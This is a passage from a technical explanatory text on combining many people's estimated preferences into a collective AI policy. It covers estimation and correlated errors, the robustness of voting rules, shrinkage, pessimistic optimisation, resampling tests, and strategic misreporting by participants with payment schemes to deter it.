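The formula comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of c × s², then dividing by N². With s = 1, N = 1,000 and independent errors, the average has a standard deviation of 0.03. A correlation of c = 0.1 raises it to 0.32, about the same as averaging ten people with independent errors. Asking a million residents would hardly help, because the standard deviation can't fall below √0.1, or 0.316.

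Suppose one traffic scheme is truly better by 0.2 on average. If the estimation errors are independent, developers will almost never choose the wrong scheme, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, they will choose the wrong scheme 26% of the time.

A shared error is harmless if it raises the reward of every policy by the same amount, because it cancels when the developers compare policies. It does damage if it favours one policy, as can happen when everybody tends to pick the longer text. The fitting procedure can also add shared errors. The penalty on large weights described earlier pulls everyone's estimates towards indifference, so the average of 1,000 estimates can be very precise and still too small.

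Another error arises because the participants are only a sample of the town. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the developers know every participant's rewards exactly, the expected loss from serving the sample instead of the whole population is at most a constant divided by √N. This affects how to divide a limited number of questions among participants. Suppose residents' true preferences have a standard deviation of 1, and the developers can collect 2,000 answers to questions on which people are fairly evenly balanced. Asking 100 people 20 questions each gives an average with a standard error of about 0.11. Asking 400 people 5 questions each reduces it to about 0.07. But with so few answers per person, the estimates need a strong penalty, and the resulting bias doesn't average out.

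### Errors in the minimum

The minimum rule scores a policy by the lowest reward estimated for any resident. That estimate may be low because the resident would be badly off under the policy or because the estimate is wrong. Suppose each of 100 residents would get a reward of 0 from policy P and −1 from policy Q. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for P, which the developers know little about, and 0.3 for Q.

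The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate is expected to be about −2.5 for P and −1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −1.75 for Q. The rule chooses Q about 97% of the time, although Q is worse for every resident. A developer who averaged the same estimates would almost always choose P.

Adding residents makes the problem worse. For a policy that is worth 0 to everyone, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the two rules behave as follows:

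| People | Typical error of the average | Expected estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −3.9 |

With eight residents or fewer, P would still have the higher expected minimum. Spreading 2,000 answers over more people improves the estimate of the average but worsens the estimate of the minimum. If all residents were equally well off, the estimated minimum would be too low by about 1.1 with 100 people giving 20 answers each, and by about 2.7 with 400 people giving 5 each.

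Shared errors do less harm here, because they shift all the estimates together instead of producing a few extreme ones. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the expected minimum would be about −0.8 for P and −1.2 for Q, and the rule would choose P about two-thirds of the time.

Estimation errors can also make the rule protect the wrong people. Suppose everyone is equally well off under a policy, but ten residents have answered few questions, so their errors have a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.5 for the other ninety. The person who looks worst off will be one of the ten about 95% of the time. The bias matters much less when somebody is actually far below everyone else. If one resident in the first example got −5 from P, the expected estimated minimum would be almost exactly −5.

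The family of rules from Park and colleagues lies between these extremes. With many people and independent normal errors, its score for a policy that is worth the same to everyone is off by about

a × s²/2

This bias is zero for the average, where a = 0. With a = −1, P scores −0.5 and Q scores −1.05, so the rule still chooses P. It chooses Q once a falls below about −2.2. Unlike the error in an average, this bias doesn't shrink as more people take part, so a strong preference for equality requires more accurate estimates for each person.

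### Errors in predicted rankings

Voting rules use only the order of each person's rewards, so an error matters only if it changes a ranking. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They needed such a rule for a system that distributes donated food.

They assume that each person has a true ranking and that the developers' prediction is a random variation on it. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of options it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. This is the *Mallows model*, from 1957. Statisticians usually apply it to many people's noisy views of one correct ranking, but here each person has their own true ranking.

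If Ana's true ranking of three options is A, B, C and φ is 0.5, the prediction is fully correct 38% of the time. Each of the two rankings with one wrong pair has a 19% probability, each of the two with two wrong pairs has 10%, and the complete reversal has 5%. Options close together in the true ranking change places more often than options far apart.

Developers can't observe φ, but they can measure how often their models predict a comparison correctly. In the food system this accuracy, β, was about 0.9. The researchers relate it to φ by supposing that the comparisons are between a person's first option and the option in position κ:

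β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

If κ = 2, so that every comparison is between neighbours, an accuracy of 0.9 gives φ = 0.11. Predictions would then reverse the first and tenth options only about once in 50 million times, which is implausibly good. At the same accuracy, φ is 0.49 for κ = 5 and 0.71 for κ = 10. The researchers don't claim that real comparisons have this form. They prove their main result for every κ because they expect some value of κ to describe the actual accuracy.

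#### Why the Borda count is robust

Theorem 1 concerns two options whose true average Borda scores differ by at least 2s, where s is at least a constant times κ log κ. The constant depends on the accuracy β and on a number ε, which the developers can set as low as they like. With N people, the Borda count on the predicted rankings puts the two options in the right order with probability at least 1 − εᴺ. When ε is below 1, this bound limits the chance of a mistake to an amount that shrinks exponentially as people are added.

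The proof first shows that, for one person, the chance that a prediction moves an option down by s or more places is at most φˢ/(1 − φ). For the option's average score to fall by s, the falls across all N people's rankings must add up to N × s places. The researchers count the ways to divide those places among the people and, for each division, multiply the individual probabilities. For a large enough s, the product shrinks faster than the number of divisions grows.

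With 100 people and φ = 0.5, the inequality behind the theorem caps the chance of a swap at about 1 in 7,000 when the average scores differ by 13 points. When they differ by 12 points, the cap is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

However many people take part, two options' true average scores must differ by some minimum amount for the Borda count to order them reliably, because errors in rankings don't average to zero. A prediction can only move a person's first choice down and their last choice up. Suppose there are 40 options and φ is 0.5. Option X is first for 67% of people and last for the rest, while everybody ranks option Y fourteenth. The true average scores are 26.1 for X and 26.0 for Y. In the predictions, X loses about one point wherever it is first and gains about one wherever it is last, so its average falls to 25.8 while Y's stays at 26.0. With enough people, the Borda count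 will almost certainly put Y ahead.

#### How majority rules can fail

Kahng and colleagues contrast the Borda count with rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule returns that ranking. These rules include ranked pairs, Copeland's method (which counts how many rivals each option beats) and the Kemeny rule (which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs). Theorem 2 covers any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of options from three up. It shows that a large enough group can have true rankings with a large majority on every pair, yet every such rule will very probably return a different ranking from the predictions than from the true rankings.

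The construction has a majority that ranks X first, Y second and the other options after them, and a minority with the same order except that X is last. X should therefore win every head-to-head vote. But predictions often swap X and Y for the majority, who rank them next to each other, and almost never for the minority, who rank Y first and X last. Nearly all the mistakes between X and Y therefore take votes away from X.

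In the proof, with 40 options, φ = 0.5 and 1,000 people, 62.5% of people belong to the majority, who prefer X to Y. The predictions place X above Y for only two thirds of the majority and almost nobody in the minority, so X's support against Y falls from 62.5% to about 41.7%. The majority rules then rank Y above X. Adding more people makes this outcome more certain.

The Borda count gives the same answer on the true and predicted rankings in this example, but X doesn't win in either. Its true average score is 24.4, compared with 38.4 for Y. A rule can be robust to prediction errors and still make a poor choice. For example, a rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would be perfectly robust. The Borda count selects the option with the highest average score, which may not be the one that beats every rival, so its robustness doesn't make it suitable for a town that wants the latter.

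#### The simulations

Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. They generated each voter's true ranking by randomly varying either a fixed order or its reverse, using the fixed order for 100%, 70% or 50% of voters. They generated many sets of noisy predictions for values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9 and recorded how often the Borda count reversed each pair of options.

When everyone's ranking came from the same order and φ was 0.3 or less, the Borda count never reversed a pair. At φ = 0.4, it reversed even the closest pairs less than 1% of the time. At φ = 0.9, it ordered the closest pairs correctly only slightly more often than chance. In every simulation, whatever the mix of true rankings, mistakes quickly became rarer as the difference in average scores grew. The researchers didn't simulate any other voting rule, so these results can't show how much better the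 Borda count is than the alternatives.

*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) compares several voting rules under a different kind of noise. In its simulations, people rank three candidates at random, and each ballot then has a small chance of being replaced by another random one. The table shows how often the winner changes.

| Rule | 1% chance per ballot | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
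| Plurality (most first places) | 6.6% | 14.9% | 20.9% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 18.5% | 24.3% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 18.8% | 24.3% |

The Borda count is only slightly more stable than the Kemeny rule, one of the majority rules that Theorem 2 covers. It exceeds Copeland's method in stability by a larger margin, but it is no more stable than plurality. Theorem 2 shows that majority rules can fail badly on some sets of rankings, but on random sets the difference between rules can be small.

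#### When the errors are not independent

The proof of Theorem 1 multiplies the error probabilities of predictions for different people, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose 100 people have the same true ranking and every prediction contains the same mistake. With φ = 0.5, the Borda count then reverses any two neighbouring options a third of the time, as it would with one person. Models that share features, training data or a choice model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Developers therefore can't rely much on the theorem until they have checked how strongly prediction errors are correlated across people.

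### Correct rankings with the wrong reward sizes

Developers may also know everyone's ranking but misjudge how much people care. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies the worst case, assuming that each person's rewards are non-negative and add up to 1.

In one of their examples, adapted here to ten options, nine equal groups each have a different favourite, and everybody ranks the tenth option second. The developers estimate that each person gets a reward of 0.5 from their favourite and 0.5 from the tenth option. If that is right, the tenth option has an average reward of 0.5, nine times as much as any other. If people care only about their favourites, the tenth option is worth nothing to anyone. A rule that never risks getting zero reward cannot choose the tenth option, so it gets only a ninth of the possible reward when the estimates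 are right.

The researchers propose a rule with an adjustable number λ. For each option, the rule adds up the estimated rewards of only the people who rank it first. It shortlists the options whose totals are within a factor of λ of the highest, then picks the one that the most people rank first. With M options, the best possible reward is at most λM times the rule's reward when the estimates are right, and at most M³/λ times when they are arbitrarily wrong. For ten options, λ = 1 gives factors of 10 and 1,000, and λ = 10 gives 100 in both cases. Up to constant factors, no deterministic rule can offer a better tradeoff. These are worst-case guarantees, so typical losses could be far smaller.

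### What more people and more answers can fix

Park and colleagues give a bound on the whole process, from each person's comparisons to the collective policy. Their method learns k shared features and k weights for each of N people, who answer m comparisons each. Theorem 4.1 limits the loss relative to any chosen target policy. Leaving out constants that depend on the choice model, the square of the loss is at most a constant times

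k × G/(N × m) + (k + log(N/δ))/m + λB²

Here G measures how many reward functions the model can express, δ is the chance the bound fails, B limits the size of the personal weights, and λ is a positive number that widens the set of reward functions the method considers. The constant in front grows if the comparisons don't cover the kinds of outcomes the target policy would produce.

The part with N × m looks as if it would vanish with enough people, but G also grows with N because each new person brings k new weights. If the shared features are weighted sums of d original ones, G is roughly d × k + N × k times a logarithm. Up to that logarithm, this part of the bound is

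(k²/m) × (d/N + 1)

With d = 4,096, the bracket falls from 42 for 100 people to 1.4 for 10,000, but it never falls below 1. As in the bound for a single person, more participants help estimate the shared features but not the personal weights. The middle part grows slightly with N because the guarantee must hold for everyone at once. The last part doesn't depend on the amount of data, but the theorem holds for every positive λ, so the developers can make it negligible by choosing a small λ.

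The proof works for the average but has a gap for the other rules in the family. It assumes that small errors in people's reward differences cause only small errors in the combined score. Suppose Ana's true rewards for two answers are 1 and 0, and the estimates are 0 and −1. The estimated difference is correct, so no comparison could reveal the mistake. But with a = −1, Ana's preference counts as 0.63 under the true rewards and 1.72 under the estimates. No finite constant can therefore bound the error in the combined score by the error in reward differences. The bound might still hold if something else fixed the level of each person's rewards, such as a reward formula without a free constant.

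#### Does the lower bound fit with averaging?

By Theorem 4.2, no method can reduce the worst-case loss below a constant times √(k/m), a limit that doesn't depend on the number of people. This seems to contradict the simple arithmetic for the average, since averaging independent errors over 1,000 people should make them about 32 times smaller.

In a choice between two options, the expected loss from estimation error depends on the number of people whose rewards are averaged. The loss is greatest, at about 0.17 standard errors, when the true difference in reward between the options is about 0.75 standard errors. For one person who has given 20 evenly balanced answers, the standard error is 0.45, so the largest expected loss is about 0.08. For the average of 1,000 such people with independent, unbiased errors, the largest expected loss is about 0.002.

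The discrepancy comes from the proof, which reuses hard cases for one person. In these cases, two answers differ so little in reward that m comparisons can't reliably show which is better. The proof then calculates the group's loss as if everyone lost this much in the same direction and nobody's answers helped estimate anyone else's preference. These two conditions can't both hold. If everyone prefers the same answer, the developers have N × m comparisons as evidence for it. If people's preferences vary independently, they mostly cancel out, so the group loses very little from choosing the wrong answer.

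The limit holds for a single person and can also hold for the minimum rule. If everybody except Ana does well under every policy, her reward alone determines the minimum, and her neighbours' answers can't make up for having too few of hers. But the proof doesn't establish the limit for the average of a large group.

The upper bound also leaves out the benefit of averaging, because its proof replaces the square of the average error with the average of the squared errors. For 1,000 people with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 1. The replacement never makes the bound too low, but the bound no longer reflects that independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Park and colleagues describe their method as near-optimal because the upper and lower bounds roughly match. For the average reward, the bounds match partly because neither accounts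 for this cancellation.

Their method's errors aren't fully independent, though. A mistake in the shared features affects everybody's estimated rewards, so averaging across people can't remove it. The mistake shrinks as the total number of answers grows, unless the features leave out something people care about.

### How one person's answers affect everyone

In the two-stage method with averaging, an error of 1 in Ana's estimated reward changes the average across N people by 1/N. Under pooled training, her influence also depends on how unusual her answers are and what the questions are about. Wojtowicz and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of a small change, assuming that every person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The trained system then chooses between two options at random, with the probabilities that the pooled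 model predicts.

Suppose the developers move a little of the training weight onto person n's answers to question z. For each unit of weight moved, average welfare changes by

(pₙ − p̂) × (x · η)

Here pₙ is the probability that person n picks the first option, and p̂ is the pooled model's prediction. The list x contains the feature differences between the two options, and η shows how much welfare each feature difference can add.

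The formula follows from the pulls of all the answers cancelling out at the best pooled estimate. Counting one person's answers more heavily upsets this balance by (pₙ − p̂) × x, so the pooled weights move until the pulls cancel again. They move furthest along features that the training questions provide little information about. η combines this sensitivity with the effect of the new weights on the questions people ask in practice.

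In the earlier example, where 60% of residents prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 5, the pooled model picks A 53.1% of the time. With a single question, η is simply the average preference for A, or −0.8. For someone in the majority, who picks A 88.1% of the time, the formula gives

(0.881 − 0.531) × (−0.8) = −0.28

For someone in the minority it gives +0.42, so moving 1% of the training weight onto minority answers would raise average welfare by about 0.004. To find the effect on one person, we replace the average preference with that person's own. The same shift lowers each majority resident's welfare by about 0.010 and raises each minority resident's by about 0.026.

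The majority and minority effects cancel, since 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0. The researchers prove that this always happens under pooled training when people answer as the model assumes. The best possible training weights would meet a much stronger condition, with zero effect for each source of answers still in use. Whenever a source has a non-zero effect, the developers could raise average welfare by changing its weight. In this example, the best weighting uses only the minority's answers.

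The formula also shows why unusual questions can matter so much. Suppose questions about tables make up 1% of the training data but 5% of what residents ask, and tables are unrelated to the other features. If the pooled model is equally unsure about table questions and other questions, an answer about tables has five times as much influence as it would if the two shares were equal, so a careless one does correspondingly more harm.

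Developers can't apply the formula directly because it requires everyone's true rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore checked how reliably they could estimate a related quantity from real data, the change in one person's welfare when another person is left out of the training data. They randomly split each participant's comparisons in half, estimated all these changes from each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates.

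| Decisions | Comparisons per person | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 0.90 |
| Food donations | 45 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 0.39 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 69 | 0.08 |

Only the kidney data, which had hundreds of answers per person, gave stable results. Most projects collect a few dozen answers per person, so developers could easily misjudge who is helping or harming whom.

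### Why optimisation finds overestimated policies

Developers search for the policy with the highest estimated score, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because its score is an overestimate. The chosen policy's estimated score is therefore too high on average, even if the estimates for individual policies are unbiased.

Suppose the developers compare 100 policies whose true average rewards have a standard deviation of 0.32. The estimation errors have the same standard deviation and are independent across policies, as might happen with 1,000 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. On average, the policy with the highest estimate looks 1.13 better than a typical policy but is actually 0.57 better. The truly best policy is 0.80 better, so the expected welfare loss is 0.23. If the error in each policy's score were only 0.03, the loss would be less than 0.01.

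Training searches far more than 100 policies, and every extra feature gives it another direction in which to exploit errors. Suppose the average of the residents' true weights is a vector of length 1, and the policy can move a distance of 1 in any direction in feature space. The best policy gains 1 in average reward. With 1,000 people and independent errors of standard deviation 1 in each person's weights, each estimated average weight is off by about 0.03. With 8 features, the policy chosen from these estimates gains 0.996. With 4,096 features, the small errors add up, and the chosen policy gains only 0.44 although its estimated gain is 2.26.

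The welfare loss from estimation errors can be small when the system has few options to choose from. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a system would lose by treating people's rewards as weighted sums of features when they also included squared terms. The system only had to choose between the two options in each recorded comparison, and the loss was between 0.9% and 4.0% in the four datasets. In the kidney data, where the formula with squared terms predicted people's choices better, it was 1.1%. The two formulas led to different choices mainly when the average preference was nearly balanced, so a wrong choice reduced welfare only slightly. A chatbot that can write any answer has many more opportunities to find one whose reward is overestimated.

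Optimisation also favours the policies developers know least about. If 50 familiar policies have errors of 0.1, 50 unfamiliar ones have errors of 1, and all are equally good, the policy with the highest estimate will almost always be unfamiliar. Under the minimum rule, this partly offsets the bias against uncertain policies. One policy like P from the earlier example has an expected estimated minimum of −2.5, but the highest estimated minimum among 100 such policies is about −1.65 on average, slightly above Q's −1.75. The number of unfamiliar policies in the search can therefore determine whether the rule is too cautious or too reckless. Pessimistic optimisation deliberately penalises this uncertainty by scoring each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

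## Protecting the collective policy against bad estimates and dishonest answers

### Choosing the best worst case

Park and colleagues use pessimistic optimisation to choose a collective policy. The method works for a group much as it does for one person.

1. Fit everyone's rewards together, and collect all the combinations of reward functions that fit almost as well, with a separate limit on each resident's errors.
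2. Combine the residents' rewards with the chosen rule, and find the lowest score that each policy gets under any of these combinations, measured against a reference policy.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so step 2 needs a reference policy, such as the version the town already uses. Suppose a familiar policy seems to improve on it by 0.5, give or take 0.2, and an untried policy by 0.8, give or take 0.9. Their worst cases are 0.3 and −0.1, so the method chooses the familiar one. The town may therefore never try the other policy, even if it is better.

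The method can also be far more cautious than the data require. Because each resident has a separate limit, the worst case has every estimate wrong in the same direction. If 1,000 residents' estimates each have a standard error of 0.5, a range of two standard errors lowers the worst-case average by 1. Independent errors would rarely move the average by more than 0.03. Developers who average rewards could limit the error in the average instead, but they would have to allow for shared errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the limit should be about 0.3.

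Finding the worst case also requires a lot of computation. Park and colleagues left this step out of their experiments for that reason, so the experiments don't show how well pessimism works.

### Shrinking poorly measured people towards the group

*Shrinkage* pulls poorly measured people towards the group average, as the hierarchical models for observed behaviour do. In the usual formula, a person's own estimate gets the weight

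V / (V + s²)

where V is the variance of true rewards across people and s is the standard error of that person's estimate. The group average gets the rest. This reduces the typical error, and it is especially useful with the minimum rule, which otherwise tends to pick out whoever has the noisiest estimate.

Shrinkage can hide the preferences of unusual minorities. Suppose 98% of residents give answers with tables a reward of 0.5 compared with plain text, while the 2% who use screen readers give them −4. The average is 0.41 and the variance V is about 0.40. If a screen-reader user's own feedback correctly gives an estimate of −4, with a standard error of 1, shrinkage changes the estimate to −0.84. With a standard error of 2, the estimate becomes +0.01, and a voting rule would count this person as a supporter of tables.

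When everyone's data is equally good, shrinkage leaves the average reward unchanged, because it pulls high estimates down by as much as it pulls low ones up. Shrinkage therefore harms minorities mainly under rules that protect the worst-off, under voting rules, or when the minority has given fewer answers than everyone else.

A more accurate description of the population reduces the damage. The formula above treats rewards as spread evenly around one average. If the developers instead assume two groups, at 0.5 and −4, the same person's estimate stays at −4.0 when the standard error is 1 but becomes −0.4 when it is 2. They can do this only if enough screen-reader users took part for the second group to show up in the data. Methods that rely on a few shared features also make people look more alike, and no single number measures this effect.

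Developers can also protect minorities by setting a floor on each person's estimated welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average reward while keeping everyone above such a floor, for example the welfare they would get from a system that chose at random. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to only the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, maximising the average without a floor left some of them worse off than random choice. Raising the floor removed this harm but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. Some of those people may appear to need protection only because their welfare was poorly estimated.

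### Keeping several reward functions in play

Two sources of information about the same person's preferences sometimes disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation despite wanting to eat healthily.

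Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence, works badly when a person's words and behaviour conflict. Suppose Alice's words imply that toast is worth 3 more than cake to her, and her behaviour implies that it is worth 3 less, each with a standard error of 0.5. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.35. The system would then treat her as indifferent with high confidence, although neither source supports that. This happens because the calculation assumes that both choice models are right, when at least one of them is wrong.

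Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a wider distribution over reward functions, with four properties:

- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It includes the tradeoffs in between.
- Where both sources recommend the same behaviour, most of the distribution does too.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend are about equally likely.

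In one example, Alice can choose from four flights: 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. She said she wanted the shortest flight, but she usually books cheap ones. Each flight is best under some tradeoff between what she said and what she usually books, so an assistant should ask her before booking one.

The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works out how a system would behave under each source's rewards and keeps the reward functions that are consistent with behaviour between the two. In a small simulated environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well. No method can fully achieve both, because the third property preserves any mistake the two sources share, and a distribution over reward functions wide enough to correct it gives less guidance on what to do.

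A system with several candidate reward functions can act on what they agree about and avoid steps that would rule out any of them. For example, the town could paint a new traffic scheme on the road before pouring concrete. But this approach is suited to conflicting evidence about one person. When Ana likes a scheme and Ben hates it, both estimates may be right, and the aggregation rule should resolve the conflict.

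*Preference-robust optimisation*, from operations research, also plans for the worst case over a set of reward functions, and it narrows that set by asking questions. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) applies it to financial risk, where the worst case determines how much capital to hold. Each answer rules out the reward functions that disagree with it, and the algorithm designs the next question to shrink the remaining set effectively. The method also allows for people who treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

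Permanently ruling out reward functions is risky when people make mistakes. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people repeat their choices between risky options only about 75–85% of the time. Someone who is 80% consistent gives the wrong answer to about 11% of questions, if every question is equally hard. After 20 questions, there is about a 91% chance that a mistake has ruled out the true reward function. Chen and Liu instead fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, with a term for random error, and require it to have a plausible shape. Park and colleagues' set also tolerates mistakes, because it includes every reward function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best estimate.

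### Asking the people whose answers could change the decision

More answers help most when they could change the choice. Suppose the town will adopt traffic scheme X if it has a higher total reward than scheme Y, and the estimates for three residents are:

| | Estimated gain from X over Y | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.3 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | −1 | 1.5 |

The total favours X by 0.5, with a standard error of 1.56, so there is about a 37% chance that Y is really better. Halving Ana's standard error would leave that chance at 37%. Reducing Chloe's to 0.3 would cut it to 17% if her estimate stayed the same, and if her estimate changed, Y might turn out to be better. The next questions should therefore go to Chloe.

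The aggregation rule determines whose answers could change the outcome, and only those people are worth asking for more feedback. Under the minimum rule, they are the people who might be worst off under one of the leading options. Under a majority vote, they are the people who seem close to indifferent, and asking them helps only if the vote is close.

This approach means more work for the people who are already hardest to measure, some of whom gave few answers because they had little time. Developers should also decide in advance when to stop collecting answers. If they stop as soon as one scheme looks clearly better, they will often stop after a run of misleading answers.

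### A resampling test

Before adopting a policy, developers can test how much it depends on the particular answers they happened to collect.

1. For each resident, draw a new set of answers at random from that resident's own. Draw as many as the resident gave, and allow repeats.
2. Refit everything, including the shared features, the personal weights and any shrinkage.
3. Put the new estimates on a common scale, combine them with the same rule and optimise a new policy.
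4. Record the decision. Estimate how much each resident gains or loses compared with the original policy, using answers kept out of both fits.
5. Repeat this several hundred times.
6. Report how often the decision changed and which residents gained or lost when it did.
7. Run the test again, this time redrawing the residents as well as their answers, to see how much the result depends on who took part.

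For the three residents above, about 37% of the runs would result in Y. In those runs, Ana loses about 2, while Ben gains about 0.5 and Chloe about 1 by the original estimates. With 500 runs, the 37% figure is accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

The test has to measure changes in the policy, because a small change in rewards can change the policy a lot. Under the standard training objective that Halpern and colleagues describe, the probability of an answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 1, the better answer gets a probability of 52%. With β = 50, it gets 99.3%, but if a redraw reverses the difference in reward, the same answer gets 0.7%.

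Retraining a large language model hundreds of times costs too much. Developers can instead use each refitted reward model to choose from a fixed list of candidate answers, and fully retrain the language model only a few times.

The test measures errors due to chance but not those due to a wrong choice model, because the redrawn answers contain the same habits as the originals. It can also miss chance errors when someone's answers are one-sided. If Ana picked the fuller answer 20 times out of 20, every redraw will give the same result. Developers can avoid this by simulating new answers from her fitted reward model, provided its penalty on large weights keeps the predicted probabilities of her choices away from 0% and 100%.

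### When dishonest answers pay

Residents may also answer dishonestly to move the result their way. In Park and colleagues' example from the introduction, everyone but the last person reports (0.2, 0.8). The last person's true view is (0.6, 0.4), and they move the result from (1/3, 2/3) to that view by reporting (13/15, 2/15).

The lie works because the rule takes only the lowest share anyone gives each option, then rescales those shares to add up to 1. The last person can't raise the first option's lowest share above 0.2, but can lower the second option's. If they give the second option a share of x, the first option ends up with 0.2/(0.2 + x), which equals 0.6 when x is 2/15.

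Others can respond the same way. If one of them gives the first option a share of 1/30, the result returns to (0.2, 0.8). The last person can then restore (0.6, 0.4) by lowering the second option's share to 1/45. As each side reacts, both shares move towards zero and become less informative about what anyone wants.

Adding up rewards has the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can adapt to the town. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to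 0.

They also construct a case in which one liar destroys nearly all of the group's welfare by claiming to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. The lie works only if the liar's claimed reward can outweigh everyone else's combined. Rescaling each person's rewards to the same range would prevent this.

Voters can manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they actually prefer it. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them swap C and A, the scores become 24 for B, 23 for C and 22 for A, so B wins. If all nine swap them, A, their last choice, wins with 29 points.

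Lederer (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that this problem extends beyond Borda. With four or more options, any rule that treats all voters alike and returns the shared ranking when everybody agrees will sometimes let a voter bring the group's ranking closer to their own by lying. A computer search produced the proof, and a separate proof checker verified it. Lederer also shows that for the Borda count and similar scoring rules, there is no limit to how many times better off lying can make a voter. Pooled training shares the problem where it behaves like a Borda count, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

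### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues propose a payment scheme that makes honesty the best strategy. It adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. The scheme picks the result with the smallest total distance from everybody's reported views. Each person then pays for the harm they do to the others, measured by how much their participation increases the others' total distance from the result.

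Suppose each of five residents reports a percentage for the first option, and distance is measured by the squared difference. The result is then the average report. Four residents report 20, and the fifth resident's true view is 60.

| Last resident reports | Result | Distance from true view | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 60 (honest) | 28 | 1,024 | 256 | 1,280 |
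| 100 | 36 | 576 | 1,024 | 1,600 |

Reporting honestly is the last resident's best choice, whatever the others say. Their total cost is their own distance from the result plus everyone else's, minus an amount they can't influence. If they report honestly, the rule minimises the sum of those distances, so no other report can lower their cost.

A practical objection is that people who do the work of giving feedback would have to pay for it. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges through taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay each person. Paying everyone a fixed fee larger than any possible charge would preserve the incentives and leave everyone with a positive income. But the charges fall mostly on people with unusual views. When all five residents answer honestly, the last pays 256 and the others pay 16 each. The scheme also assumes that everyone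 trades money against influence at the same rate, so a rich resident who barely notices the charge still has a reason to exaggerate.

The guarantee weakens further when the inputs contain errors. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies payments for combining reported reward models and finds that honesty is then only approximately optimal. Rawat describes older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. These payments give people a reason to answer carefully, but a resident with strong views on the traffic scheme may care more about the outcome than the payment.

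### What honesty costs without payments

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by answering dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method for k people can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If three or more options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule without randomness is to follow one fixed voter. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, all share a second choice worth just under 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. Following one voter yields a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice yields nearly 100. Another version of the theorem extends the result to random rules.

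Strategyproof methods can do much better when the decision splits into separate choices between two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues study one such system, which picks one of two answers to each question. If it counts only which answer each person prefers, exaggeration has no effect, and a vote on each question is strategyproof. Following a randomly drawn person each time is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled training becomes a vote on each question if people answer without noise and the training questions match those asked in use.

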